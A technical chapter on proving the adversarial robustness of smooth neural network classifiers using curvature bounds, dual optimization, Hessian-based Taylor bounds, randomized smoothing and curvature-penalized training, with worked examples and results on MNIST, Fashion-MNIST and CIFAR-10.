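Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) derive a closed-form certificate in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. As in the proof of the slope theorem, we follow the straight path from x to x + δ. Let r be the 2-norm of δ and G the 2-norm of the gradient ∇g_j(x).

1. At the point x + tδ, the gradient differs from ∇g_j(x) by at most K·t·r, so its length is at most G + K·t·r.
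2. As t runs from 0 to 1, the margin therefore falls at a rate of at most (G + K·t·r)·r.
3. Integrating this rate over the path gives g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − G·r − K·r²/2.

The right-hand side stays positive until r reaches the positive root of a quadratic equation:

r_j = (−G + √(G² + 2K·g_j(x))) / K.

Each rival class has its own G and K, and the certificate is the smallest r_j over all rivals. For other perturbation norms, the same formula holds if we measure the gradient and its changes in the dual norm.

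The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as margin divided by slope:

r_j = g_j(x) / (½G + ½√(G² + 2K·g_j(x))).

The square root equals G + K·r_j, which is the steepest slope that the curvature bound allows at distance r_j. The certificate thus divides the margin by the average of the slope at the input and this steepest slope. As K approaches zero, the two slopes become equal, and the formula reduces to the exact distance for a linear classifier.

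In the two-unit example, each entry of the gradient depends on one feature and changes by at most 2.5 per unit of that feature, so K = 2.5. At the input (0.3, −0.3), the margin is 0.3 and the gradient has length 0.954. The slope can reach at most 1.552 by the end of the path, so its average is at most 1.253. The certificate is therefore 0.3/1.253 ≈ 0.239, compared with 0.212 from the global slope bound of √2.

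The slope of 1.552 is steeper than this classifier ever gets. We can use both bounds by capping the slope in step 1 at √2, which raises the certificate slightly, to 0.242.

The closed form gives the largest radius that can be proved from the margin, the gradient length and K alone. The quadratic function that falls by exactly G·r + K·r²/2 in one direction matches all three values, and its boundary lies at distance r_j. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves a similar optimality result for randomized smoothing, a method that adds random noise to the input many times and predicts the most frequent class. The noise averages out sharp bends, so the probability of each class obeys a curvature-like bound for any underlying network. With Gaussian noise, the certificate is the largest that can be proved from this probability and its gradient. However, estimating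 the gradient's length takes a number of samples proportional to the number of input features.

### An earlier version without a proof

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier formula of the same form for the training loss. It replaces the loss near the input with a quadratic approximation and bounds the smallest perturbation that would raise this approximation to the misclassification threshold. The formula uses the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at the input in place of K. The Hessian may be different a short distance away, so the result is not a certificate for the network.

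Their analysis also indicates when such a formula is tight. They prove an upper bound that replaces the gradient's full length with its component along the direction of greatest curvature. If the gradient points exactly in that direction, the two bounds agree. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average absolute cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. For two random directions in this space, it would be about 0.02.

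The two directions differ in the two-unit example. The gradient points almost entirely along the first feature, but the margin curves upward along that feature, so it decreases more slowly as the input approaches the boundary. The closed form assumes that the decrease speeds up at the maximum rate.

### When curvature beats slope

Suppose L is a valid slope bound for the margin, with G ≤ L, so the slope certificate is g_j(x)/L. With one rival, the curvature certificate is at least as large when the average slope in its denominator is at most L. Solving this for K gives

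K ≤ 2L(L − G) / g_j(x).

With several rivals, Entesari and colleagues let r₀ be the smallest slope certificate and require, for every rival, K ≤ 2(g_j(x) − G·r₀)/r₀².

The condition is easiest to meet if the margin is flat at the input but steep elsewhere. In the two-unit example, the global bound L = √2 gives a limit of 4.34, and K = 2.5 is below it. The best local slope bound, 1.089, is much closer to the slope at the input and lowers the limit to 0.98, so the curvature certificate of 0.239 is smaller than the local slope certificate of 0.275.

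The advantage of using curvature is clearer for the margin g(t) = cos(100t) from the first section. At t = 0 its slope is zero, its steepest slope is 100 and its curvature constant K is 10,000. The closed form gives √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.0141, compared with 0.01 from the global slope and a true distance of 0.0157. The zero gradient gave misleading results for the penalty and the attack in that section, but it makes this certificate larger while keeping it valid, because K limits how quickly the slope can grow.

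Entesari and colleagues report that, for a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty, the curvature certificate was larger than the Lipschitz certificate at every test point. The penalty reduced the curvature bound that the certificate uses, so we cannot expect the same result for networks trained without it.

The certificate sometimes remains valid with a smaller K. Step 1 compares the gradient only with its value at x, so an anchored constant is enough. Entesari and colleagues introduced these constants and use tanh as an example. Its anchored slope constant at the point 2 is about 0.58, while its global one is 1. In the two-unit example, the gradient's anchored constant is about 1.72 instead of 2.5, which raises the closed-form certificate from 0.239 to 0.256.

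The closed form needs a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, but not a second derivative everywhere. The ELU activation, which equals z for positive z and exp(z) − 1 for negative z, qualifies even though its second derivative is undefined at 0.

### A proof that an attack succeeds

The same curvature bound can prove that a prediction does change. If we move a distance r directly against the gradient, the margin falls at first at rate G, and the slope can weaken by at most K per unit of distance. Hence

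g_j(x + δ) ≤ g_j(x) − G·r + K·r²/2.

This upper bound reaches zero at

r = (G − √(G² − 2K·g_j(x))) / K,

provided that G² ≥ 2K·g_j(x). Entesari and colleagues call the smallest such r over all rivals an attack certificate. It is an attack upper bound obtained without running an attack. If the condition fails for every rival, the parabola turns upward before it reaches zero, and the formula gives no attack certificate.

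At the input (0.3, −0.3) in the two-unit example, G² is 0.91, which is less than 2K·g = 1.5, so there is no attack certificate. At (0.1, −0.1), which is closer to the boundary, the margin is 0.1 and G is 0.779. The two formulas give lower and upper bounds of 0.109 and 0.181 on the distance to the boundary, and the true distance is 0.141.

Entesari and colleagues computed attack certificates for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy. They found certificates for 808 of the 10,000 test images, 645 of them within the standard radius of 36/255. Robust accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 49.74%, and it is at least 47.16% according to the curvature certificates.

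An ordinary gradient attack narrows this range further. In the same experiment, it reduced accuracy to 48.46%, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The attack changed about 773 correct predictions, 128 more than the attack certificates covered. Attack certificates save the time of running an attack on the images they cover, but proving that a given perturbation works only requires evaluating the network on the perturbed image.

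Attack certificates are even rarer on a network whose slope is at most 1 everywhere. On one such network, Entesari and colleagues found them for about 150 of the roughly 5,000 correctly classified images, all at distances below 0.07.

### The dual problem

The closed form replaces the network with the worst quadratic function consistent with the curvature bound K. Singla and Feizi (2020), in the earlier *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, instead keep the real margin and use a curvature bound only to ensure that an optimization problem is solvable.

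Finding the nearest boundary point means minimizing ½‖y − x‖₂² over all y with g_j(y) = 0. This is generally intractable, so they drop the constraint and add a multiple η of the margin to the objective:

d(η) = min over y of [ ½‖y − x‖₂² + η·g_j(y) ].

Any η gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. At the nearest boundary point, the margin is zero and the bracket equals half the squared distance. The minimum over all y cannot be larger than this, so √(2d(η)) is at most the true distance whenever d(η) is positive.

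The difficulty is that d(η) is itself a minimum, and a search that stops at a local minimum would return too large a value. The curvature bound removes this risk for a range of η. The Hessian of the bracket is the identity matrix plus η times the Hessian of the margin. Suppose the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian always lie between m and M, with m negative and M positive. For

−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m,

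no eigenvalue of the bracket's Hessian is negative. The bracket is then convex, and every local minimum is a global one.

Negative values of η are useless when the margin at x is positive, because choosing y = x already makes the bracket negative. So only m, the bound on how strongly the margin can curve downward, matters. If we know only the curvature constant K, then m = −K and η runs from 0 to 1/K. The best bound uses d*, the largest value of d(η) in this range.

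If the point y that minimizes the bracket lies on the decision boundary, the bound gives the true distance. The term with η vanishes at y, leaving d(η) = ½‖y − x‖₂². Since d(η) is a lower bound, no boundary point can be closer to x than y. The method then returns both the closest boundary point and a proof that it is the closest.

Singla and Feizi search for η by bisection. They raise η if the margin at the minimizing point is still positive and lower it otherwise. They try up to 30 values of η and take at most 20 gradient steps for each, while the closed form needs one gradient per rival.

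A strict proof should also account for minimizations that stop before reaching the minimum, because the bracket's value is then too high. For η below 1/K, we can correct for this by subtracting the squared length of the bracket's gradient, divided by 2(1 − ηK), from that value.

### Why the dual value is at least the closed form

For the same K, √(2d*) is never smaller than the closed-form radius r_j. By the quadratic bound, the margin at distance r from x is at least g_j(x) − G·r − K·r²/2, so

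d(η) ≥ min over r ≥ 0 of [ ½r² + η·(g_j(x) − G·r − K·r²/2) ].

We now choose η = r_j / (G + K·r_j), which is at most 1/K, so that the minimum on the right occurs at r = r_j, where the quadratic bound on the margin is zero. The right-hand side is then ½r_j², so d* is at least ½r_j².

The dual can do much better because the real margin may fall more slowly than the quadratic bound allows. In the two-unit example, η can go up to 1/2.5 = 0.4. At that limit, the minimizing point is about (0.051, −0.276), at distance 0.251 from the input, and its margin is 0.092. Hence

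d* = ½ · 0.251² + 0.4 · 0.092 ≈ 0.068,

and √(2d*) ≈ 0.369. The closed form gave 0.239 and the true distance is 0.424. The minimizing point is not on the boundary, so the answer isn't exact.

The dual cannot use the smaller anchored constant. Convexity requires a bound on the Hessian at every point the minimization ranges over, but an anchored constant only limits how much the gradient at other points differs from the gradient at x.

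### The distance reported as the certificate

Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from x to the minimizing point, not as √(2d*). In the example, this distance is 0.251. It is also a valid certificate. If a point no farther from x had a lower margin than the minimizing point, the bracket would be smaller there, which is impossible. The margin is therefore at least 0.092 throughout the ball of radius 0.251.

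But the reported distance leaves out the second term of d*, a multiple of the margin that remains at the minimizing point. The answer is exact and the distance equals √(2d*) if that margin is zero, but √(2d*) is larger if the margin is positive. *Fantastic Four* (2019) restates the dual problem and treats its solution as the certificate, which is closer to √(2d*).

The difference can be large. For g(t) = cos(100t) at t = 0, the slope is zero and the minimizing point is t = 0 for every η between 0 and 1/10,000. So the reported distance is zero, while √(2d*) is 0.0141, the same as the closed form.

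### No order always wins

Researchers classify these certificates by the highest derivative they evaluate at the input. A slope certificate evaluates only the margin and has order zero, while a curvature certificate also evaluates the gradient and has order one. Whether the gradient helps depends on K. Suppose we replace the softplus in the two-unit example with 0.01 log(1 + exp(100z)), which bends ten times as sharply. K rises from 2.5 to 25, but the margin at (0.3, −0.3) is still 0.3 and the decision boundary does not move.

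| Certificate at (0.3, −0.3) | Original softplus | Ten times sharper |
|---|---|---|
| Global slope | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Local slope | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| Closed form from curvature | 0.239 | 0.120 |
| Distance reported by Singla and Feizi | 0.251 | 0.040 |
| √(2d*) | 0.369 | 0.150 |
| True distance | 0.424 | 0.424 |

With the original softplus, the dual value is the best certificate. With the sharper softplus, all three curvature certificates are smaller than the one from the global slope, and the reported distance is a third of the closed form. As the softplus approaches a ReLU, K grows without bound and the curvature certificates shrink to zero, while the global slope bound stays at √2. Since every certificate is a valid lower bound, we can compute several and keep the largest.

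A curvature bound that holds only within a ball around the input can give a larger certificate, but the certificate cannot exceed the ball's radius, as in the slope theorem. In the original two-unit example, the curvature within distance 0.243 of the input is at most about 2.31, which raises the closed-form certificate from 0.239 to 0.243.

Singla and Feizi tried local curvature bounds on two-layer sigmoid networks. They started with the globally certified radius, bounded the curvature in a ball of that size, computed a new certificate, and repeated this five times. The average certificate on MNIST rose from 0.501 to 0.585 for ordinary training, but only from 1.672 to 1.683 for their most strongly regularized network. The procedure as described doesn't explain these increases, because it keeps the search inside a ball whose radius is the previous certificate, so the distance from x to the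 result could not grow. Local bounds did not significantly improve the certificates for deeper networks.

### How often the answer is exact

Singla and Feizi counted how often the minimizing point lies on the decision boundary for MNIST networks with sigmoid units and layers of width 1,024. They compared ordinary training with training that penalizes the curvature bound.

They also looked for the lowest margin within distance 0.5 of the image. This problem's dual minimizes the margin plus a multiple of the squared distance, so it produces the same minimizing points as before, with a multiplier of 1/η. If such a point lies exactly at distance 0.5, it is the worst perturbation of that size. The last two columns give the share of images for which each problem had an exact solution.

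| Layers | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Exact distance | Exact worst case at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 98.77% | 2.24% | 5.05% |
| 2 | yes | 98.30% | 44.17% | 100% |
| 3 | no | 98.52% | 0.12% | 0% |
| 3 | yes | 97.60% | 22.59% | 100% |
| 4 | no | 98.22% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 4 | yes | 95.24% | 19.53% | 100% |

On the ordinary networks, the curvature bound is so large that η must stay close to zero, so the minimizing point stays close to the image and almost never reaches the boundary. The penalty widens the range of η. On the penalized networks, the minimizing points reached a distance of at least 0.5 for every image, but for most images they did not reach the boundary. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point with two layers and by three points with four layers.

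The sign of the exact lowest margin determines whether an image is robust against the rival class at radius 0.5, so an incomplete method gave a definite answer for every image on these networks.

These results concern one rival class, which is the class with the second-highest score unless Singla and Feizi state otherwise. Another class may have a nearer boundary, as with the linear classifier in the first section, so the share of images with a proved nearest boundary may be lower than it appears from the table.

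Singla and Feizi contrast these results with the NP-completeness of the problem for ReLU networks and argue that smooth activations can be critical for strong guarantees. The results support a narrower conclusion, that the problem becomes easy when the proved curvature bound is small compared with the slope. Smoothness alone is not enough, because smooth networks with sharper activations can imitate ReLU networks as closely as we like, and the ordinary sigmoid networks had low rates.

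### Using the Hessian at the input

The curvature constant describes the worst curvature anywhere, but the Hessian at the input is available just as the gradient is. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, add it to the bound. Their method, HiTaB, also needs a constant T that limits how fast the Hessian can change:

‖∇²g_j(u) − ∇²g_j(v)‖₂ ≤ T‖u − v‖₂.

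They work with upper bounds on a network's output. Converted to a lower bound on the margin, their inequality reads

g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) + ⟨∇g_j(x), δ⟩ + ½⟨δ, ∇²g_j(x)δ⟩ − T·r³/6.

The last term covers the error of the quadratic approximation. It scales with r³, so halving r divides it by eight but divides the K·r²/2 term in the closed form by only four.

Minimizing the right-hand side over all δ of length r usually has no closed-form solution. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore bound each term separately. Let ν be the strongest downward curvature at the input, meaning the absolute value of the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue if that eigenvalue is negative, and zero otherwise. Then

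g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − G·r − ½ν·r² − T·r³/6.

The certified radius is the value of r at which the right-hand side reaches zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab also state the radii at which each additional derivative improves the bound:

| Bound | Largest possible fall of the margin | Improves on the row above when |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | L·r | |
| Gradient and K | G·r + K·r²/2 | r ≤ 2(L − G)/K |
| Gradient, Hessian and T | G·r + ν·r²/2 + T·r³/6 | r ≤ 3(K − ν)/T |

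Neither limit is negative, because the slope at the input cannot exceed L and the curvature there cannot exceed K. Using the Hessian helps most when the network's curvature at the input is far below its maximum, and it always helps at small enough radii if ν is below K. At larger radii the cubic term dominates. HiTaB computes all three bounds and uses the best one, so it is never worse than the closed form with the same constants.

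In the two-unit example with the original softplus, the curvature at the input is 0.45, far below the maximum of 2.5, and T is about 9.62. Using the Hessian improves the bound at every radius up to 0.64. It raises the certificate from 0.239 to 0.266, still below the 0.275 from the local slope. Bounding the terms separately lowers the certificate here because it applies downward curvature along the second feature to a path that runs mainly along the first. With two features, we can minimize the full expression numerically, which raises the certificate to 0.293. In their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab found that such refinements brought modest gains relative to the extra computation.

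Such bounds suit branch and bound because the cubic term soon becomes negligible as the pieces of the input region shrink. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also uses first- and second-order Taylor bounds in branch and bound, to verify networks used to prove that a control system is stable.

HiTaB is difficult to apply to images for two reasons. First, the Hessian is large, with about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 features. Hessian-vector products avoid storing it, but the iterative methods that use them can underestimate ν, just as power iteration underestimates a matrix norm. Second, Entesari and Fazlyab bound the terms for max-norm perturbations of size ε through the 2-norm, which multiplies the quadratic term by n and the cubic term by n^1.5 for n features. For CIFAR-10, n^1.5 is about 170,000.

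To compute T, Entesari and Fazlyab work through a fully connected network layer by layer. Let a(x) be the outputs of one layer and F a unit in the next layer. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the unit's output with respect to x is

Jᵀ · ∇²F · J + Σ_i (∂F/∂a_i) · ∇²a_i,

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of a. To bound how fast a product changes, we add up the rate of change of each factor times the largest possible sizes of the others. For example, ∇²F changes by at most T_F per unit of change in a. The vector a changes by at most L_a per unit of change in x, and each of the two factors J has norm at most L_a. This part of the bound is therefore T_F · L_a³.

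The constants for a single unit follow from its weights and activation function. For instance, T_F is the Lipschitz constant of the activation's second derivative times the cube of the weight vector's length. Sigmoid, tanh and softplus have such a Lipschitz constant, but ELU does not because its second derivative jumps at 0. LipLT gives the slope bounds for each layer, and Entesari and colleagues' 2024 method gives the curvature bounds. One term of T contains the cube of the slope bound L_a, so overestimating L_a by a factor of two makes that term eight times too large.

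## Bounding and penalizing a network's curvature

Every curvature certificate needs a proved upper bound on K, and a smaller bound gives a larger certified radius. As with slopes, the bound must be computed from the weights, not from samples. Singla and Feizi derived such a bound for deep networks and added it to the training loss so that training would increase the certified radius.

### One hidden layer

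For a network with one hidden layer, we can differentiate Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient formula once more. With u_r again for the input weights of hidden unit r and v_r for the difference between its two output weights, the Hessian of the margin is

∇²g_j(y) = Σ_r v_r σ″(⟨u_r, y⟩) u_r u_rᵀ.

The margin's curvature along a direction d of length 1 is therefore Σ_r v_r σ″(⟨u_r, y⟩) ⟨u_r, d⟩². Unit r contributes to this curvature only to the extent that d aligns with its input weights u_r.

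The input y affects the Hessian only through the factors σ″. Suppose σ″ always lies between h_low and h_high. To get an upper bound, Singla and Feizi replace σ″ with h_high in units with positive v_r and with h_low in units with negative v_r, which makes the sum a fixed matrix P. The opposite choice gives a fixed matrix N. For any input, the curvature in every direction lies between the values that N and P give, so all eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between m, the lowest eigenvalue of N, and M, the highest eigenvalue of P.

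| Activation | Largest slope | Range of the second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)) | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
| Tanh | 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 |

For all three activations, h_low is at most zero and h_high is positive, so P has no negative eigenvalues and N has no positive ones. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which is therefore the one used in the bound.

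The two-unit example uses a softplus that bends ten times as sharply as the standard one, so its second derivative ranges from 0 to 2.5. Each unit takes one feature as input, with v_1 = 1 and v_2 = −1. P has 2.5 and 0 on its diagonal, and N has 0 and −2.5. So m = −2.5 and M = 2.5, which are the exact limits of the curvature.

The bound is loose when the units' curvatures cancel. If both units take the same feature as input, the true curvature is zero everywhere, but the bounds are still −2.5 and 2.5 because P and N use each unit's worst-case second derivative separately. The pair expansion for slopes has the same weakness.

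### Deep networks

In a deeper network, a unit's output can bend for two reasons. If z is the unit's input, the chain rule gives

∇²σ(z) = σ″(z) ∇z ∇zᵀ + σ′(z) ∇²z.

The first term is the bend that the unit adds, and the second passes on bends from earlier layers. Applying this rule from the output back to the input, Singla and Feizi obtain an exact formula with one term for each hidden layer i:

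∇²g_j = Σ_i J_iᵀ D_i J_i.

Here J_i is the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) of the inputs to layer i's units with respect to x. The diagonal matrix D_i has one diagonal entry per unit, equal to the unit's σ″ times the derivative of the margin with respect to the unit's output. A layer therefore contributes a lot of curvature if x strongly affects its units, their activation functions curve sharply, and the margin depends strongly on their outputs.

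To get a bound that holds everywhere, they replace each factor with an upper limit:

K = σ″_max · Σ_i R_i² · S_i.

R_i bounds how far the inputs to layer i can move per unit of change in x. It is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to layer i, multiplied by the activation's largest slope once for each earlier hidden layer. S_i bounds how much the margin can change per unit of change in a single output of layer i. To compute it, we multiply the matrices of absolute weights from the output back to layer i, multiply by the largest slope once for each hidden layer in between, and take the largest entry. R_i is squared because J_i appears twice.

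A small example has one input feature t, tanh activations and one unit per hidden layer. Every hidden unit has input weight 2, and the output weight is 1. With two hidden layers, the margin is tanh(2 tanh(2t)) plus a constant.

- In the first hidden layer, R = 2 and S = 2, which contributes 2² · 2 = 8.
- In the second, R = 4 and S = 1, which contributes 4² · 1 = 16.

The bound is 0.77 · 24 ≈ 18.5.

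| Hidden layers | Curvature bound | Largest true curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 86.2 | 54.2 |

The true curvature grows quickly with depth here, and the bound grows somewhat faster. Doubling all the weights in a network with three hidden layers multiplies the layer-product slope bound by 2⁴ = 16 and the last term of the curvature bound by 2⁷ = 128. Any slack in the matrix norms compounds in the same way.

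Wide layers add another source of slack, because absolute weights cannot cancel. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with entries of ±1/32 can preserve the length of every vector, which gives it a spectral norm of 1, but the absolute values in each row add up to 32. If three such layers with tanh units feed into output weights of magnitude 1/32, S is 1/32 for the last hidden layer, 1 for the middle one and 32 for the first. Each further layer would multiply the largest value by 32.

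Singla and Feizi compared their bound with the largest curvature they found at MNIST test images. For sigmoid networks trained without a curvature penalty, the bound was about 10 times that curvature with two layers, 170 times with three and 3,900 times with four. (They count the output layer, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer.) The true maximum curvature may be higher than any value found at the test images, so these ratios can overstate how loose the bound is.

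*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found a similar gap when bounding the curvature of part of a pretrained model with respect to an internal vector instead of the model's input. Its product-of-norms bound was 650 to 2,400 times the largest sampled curvature. The bound for the normalization step alone was loose by a factor of only 13 to 16, so most of the gap came from multiplying norms.

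### A rule for composing layers

Entesari and colleagues avoid the Hessian and bound how fast the Jacobian changes. If an inner function feeds into an outer one, the Jacobian of the whole is the outer Jacobian times the inner Jacobian. Between two inputs, both factors can change. Changing one factor at a time gives, for the 2-norm,

K ≤ L_out · K_in + K_out · L_in².

The first term accounts for the change in the inner Jacobian, which the outer function amplifies by a factor of at most L_out. The second term has two factors of L_in because the inner function moves the outer function's input by up to L_in times the original change, and multiplying by the inner Jacobian contributes another L_in. We apply the rule once per layer, starting at the input.

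On the chain of tanh units, the composition rule gives the same values as Singla and Feizi's formula. For the wide layers with entries of ±1/32, Singla and Feizi's formula gives about 33 · 0.77 ≈ 25, while the composition rule gives 3 · 0.77 ≈ 2.3 because it uses spectral norms throughout. With only one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi's formula gives the smaller value, because it uses the largest output weight, 1/32, while the simplest form of the composition rule uses the length of the whole output weight vector, 1. Treating the last hidden layer and the output as one block can remove this difference, and Entesari and Fazlyab do this when they bound how fast the Hessian changes.

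The rule also covers residual layers, which compute Hx + Gσ(Wx) and can carry the input past the activation through the matrix H. The Jacobian of such a layer is

H + G diag(σ′(Wx)) W.

H does not depend on x, so it adds to the layer's slope but not to its curvature. The layer's curvature constant is at most σ″_max · ‖G‖ · ‖W‖ times the length of the longest row of W. For networks whose layers have no H or G, Entesari and colleagues tighten this bound to σ″_max · ‖TW‖, where T is the diagonal matrix of the row lengths of W. For a layer with two units that take the same single input with weights 2 and 1, this lowers the bound from 4.47σ″_max to 4.12σ″_max.

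The same argument works for other norms, with some of the slopes and changes measured in the dual norm. It applies directly to convolutional layers and to networks with many outputs. Singla and Feizi's formula covers one output at a time. A convolution can be written as a large matrix, but Entesari and colleagues consider that this requires too much computation.

They use LipLT instead of the layer product for the slopes in the rule. They tested both curvature bounds in Singla and Feizi's certificate on a six-layer MNIST network trained with a curvature penalty, and their own bound gave larger radii. If every layer has a slope of at most 1, the rule becomes a sum of the layers' curvature constants, so each layer adds to the bound instead of multiplying it.

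### Bounds near one input

Since the closed-form certificate needs only an anchored constant, Entesari and colleagues adapt the composition rule accordingly:

K(x) ≤ L_out · K_in(x) + ‖J_in(x)‖ · K_out(x) · L_in(x).

J_in(x) is the inner function's exact Jacobian at x. Constants followed by (x) are anchored at x or, for the outer function, at the inner function's output at x. L_out is still global because a perturbation may move the outer function's input anywhere.

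In the chain with two hidden layers, the global bound of 18.5 has to cover inputs near t = 0, where the margin bends most. At t = 1, both units are close to saturation. The anchored rule gives

2 · 1.99 + 0.14 · 2.05 · 1.16 ≈ 4.3,

and the true anchored constant is about 4.0.

The anchored constants of an activation usually have no closed form. For tanh, the steepest line from the anchor to another point on the curve is tangent at that other point. Entesari and colleagues find this tangent numerically for a grid of anchors and look up the values later. A strict proof would also have to account for anchors between grid points. Averaged over the MNIST test set, their anchored slope and curvature bounds were clearly smaller than the global ones for networks of several depths.

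*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) instead restricts the bound to a region around the input. It first computes an interval for each unit's input over that region. If a tanh unit's input stays between 2 and 3, its slope lies between 0.010 and 0.071, and its second derivative is at most 0.136 in absolute value, compared with 0.770 globally. The method uses these smaller limits to bound the slopes and then the Hessian.

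For the slopes, they extend LipLT, which splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. They choose a separate slope for each unit's linear part, such as the midpoint of that unit's slope range. For the tanh unit above, this reduces the remainder's Lipschitz constant from 0.5 to about 0.03. The method needs only matrix products and norms, and a branch-and-bound search over the region uses the resulting bounds.

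Keeping separate limits for each unit is important. When Singla and Feizi tried to localize their deep formula, they used the largest slope and second derivative over all units in all layers, and the certificates barely improved. If even one unit's range includes its sharpest bend, the shared limit returns to its global value.

### ReLU networks

ReLU networks have no finite K because a ReLU's slope jumps at zero. The curvature is zero within each linear region, but that does not help once the path to the decision boundary crosses into another region.

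For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi instead bound the margin from below with a smooth function. They fix a radius ρ, compute the interval of each unit's input over the ball, and bound the ReLU on that interval between two quadratics. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, the upper quadratic is (z + 1)²/4 and the lower one is z(z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the upper quadratic equals 0.25, whereas the lowest straight line above the ReLU equals 0.5.

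They use the lower function for units that raise the margin and the upper function for units that reduce it. The sum is a quadratic function of the input that never exceeds the margin within the ball. Finding the nearest point where this function is zero is a nonconvex problem, but one of the few that we can solve efficiently. If the point lies beyond ρ, the prediction is robust at ρ and we can try a larger radius. If not, we try a smaller one. (The paper's appendix prints these two steps in reverse.)

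On an ordinary MNIST network with 1,024 hidden ReLUs, this gave an average certificate of 0.59, about 18% larger than the average from CROWN, a linear relaxation. The quadratic function replaces the missing curvature bound, but its formulas hold only on the chosen intervals. Singla and Feizi give the method only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Adding noise bounds curvature

Randomized smoothing gives a finite curvature constant K for any network, including a ReLU network. Let p(x) be the probability that a two-class classifier chooses class 1 after we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each feature of x. Singla and Feizi prove that every eigenvalue of the Hessian of p lies between −1/s² and 1/s². With s = 0.5, K is at most 4, however deep the network is.

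The proof never differentiates the classifier. We can write p(x) as an integral of the classifier's decisions, 0 or 1, weighted by a Gaussian centered at x. Moving x changes only the weights, so all derivatives fall on the Gaussian. If q is the noise vector and I the identity matrix, the Hessian is the average, over the noise that leads to class 1, of

q qᵀ/s⁴ − I/s².

Noise that leads to class 0 contributes zero. The first part is nonnegative in every direction and averages at most I/s², while the second part averages at least −I/s². Bounding the two parts separately gives a bound about twice as large as necessary, because the largest possible value of their sum in any one direction is about 0.48/s². A classifier that chooses class 1 whenever the noise in that direction exceeds s in magnitude reaches this value.

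This K applies to the smoothed probability and does not certify the original network's predictions. Estimating the probability requires many noisy samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

### Training with the bound

Singla and Feizi train the network to minimize the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty γK, where γ sets its strength. For each image, K bounds the curvature of the margin between the correct class and a rival. Computing the penalty doesn't require second derivatives of the network with respect to the input, because K depends only on the weights.

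To train on K, we need the gradient of each spectral norm. Power iteration finds unit vectors a and b with Wb = ‖W‖a, where b is the direction that W stretches most. The gradient of ‖W‖ with respect to the weights is abᵀ. Each training step changes W only slightly, so Singla and Feizi reuse the vectors from the previous step and update them with one more iteration.

Curvature-based Robust Training (CRT) also replaces each image with a perturbed one, but finds it by solving the earlier dual problem for the lowest margin within distance ρ instead of using a gradient attack. If the solution lies at distance exactly ρ, it is provably the worst case. A large curvature bound keeps the solution close to the original image, so the curvature penalty allows stronger perturbations in training as well as enlarging the certificates.

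The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.5 for sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. Both regularized versions use γ = 0.01.

| Layers | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty only | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

All these networks classify at least 97% of the original images correctly. The penalty is essential for deeper networks. With the perturbed images but γ = 0, the two-layer network still reached 95.04%, while the three- and four-layer networks had no certified images at this radius.

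With four layers, setting γ to 0.01 instead of 0 lowered the bound from about 344,000 to 10.2 and the largest curvature found at the test images from 87 to 1.7. The network became much flatter, but most of the drop in the bound came from reduced slack, as the ratio of the bound to the largest curvature found fell from 3,900 to about 6. Kuang and colleagues later found that a penalty on the layer product tightens that bound in a similar way.

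Standard adversarial training did not have this effect. A three-layer sigmoid network trained on gradient attacks was 96.14% accurate under attack at radius 0.5, but its curvature certificates covered no images. With CRT, accuracy under attack was 95.70% and certified accuracy was 94.99%.

### Certified accuracy at radius 1.58

Singla and Feizi compared CRT with two methods that train on relaxation bounds. COAP uses a convex outer approximation of the network's possible outputs, and CROWN-IBP combines linear and interval bounds. The CRT networks use softplus. For each depth, the table lists the COAP or CROWN-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy, which always used ReLU. Each cell gives accuracy and certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, in percent.

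| Dataset | Layers | CRT | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 98.68 / 69.79 | 89.49 / 44.96 |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.43 / 57.78 | 87.77 / 44.74 |
| MNIST | 4 | 95.60 / 53.19 | 90.17 / 44.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 80.31 / 54.39 | 70.73 / 48.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 78.39 / 53.4 | 70.79 / 48.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 75.61 / 49.6 | 70.21 / 48.08 |

CRT has higher accuracy and certified accuracy in every row, although its lead in certified accuracy is much smaller on Fashion-MNIST. The choice of activation does not explain the lead on MNIST, since CROWN-IBP did slightly worse there with softplus, at 41% to 42%. CRT also does worse as depth increases, while the other methods hardly change, as we would expect because its curvature bound grows.

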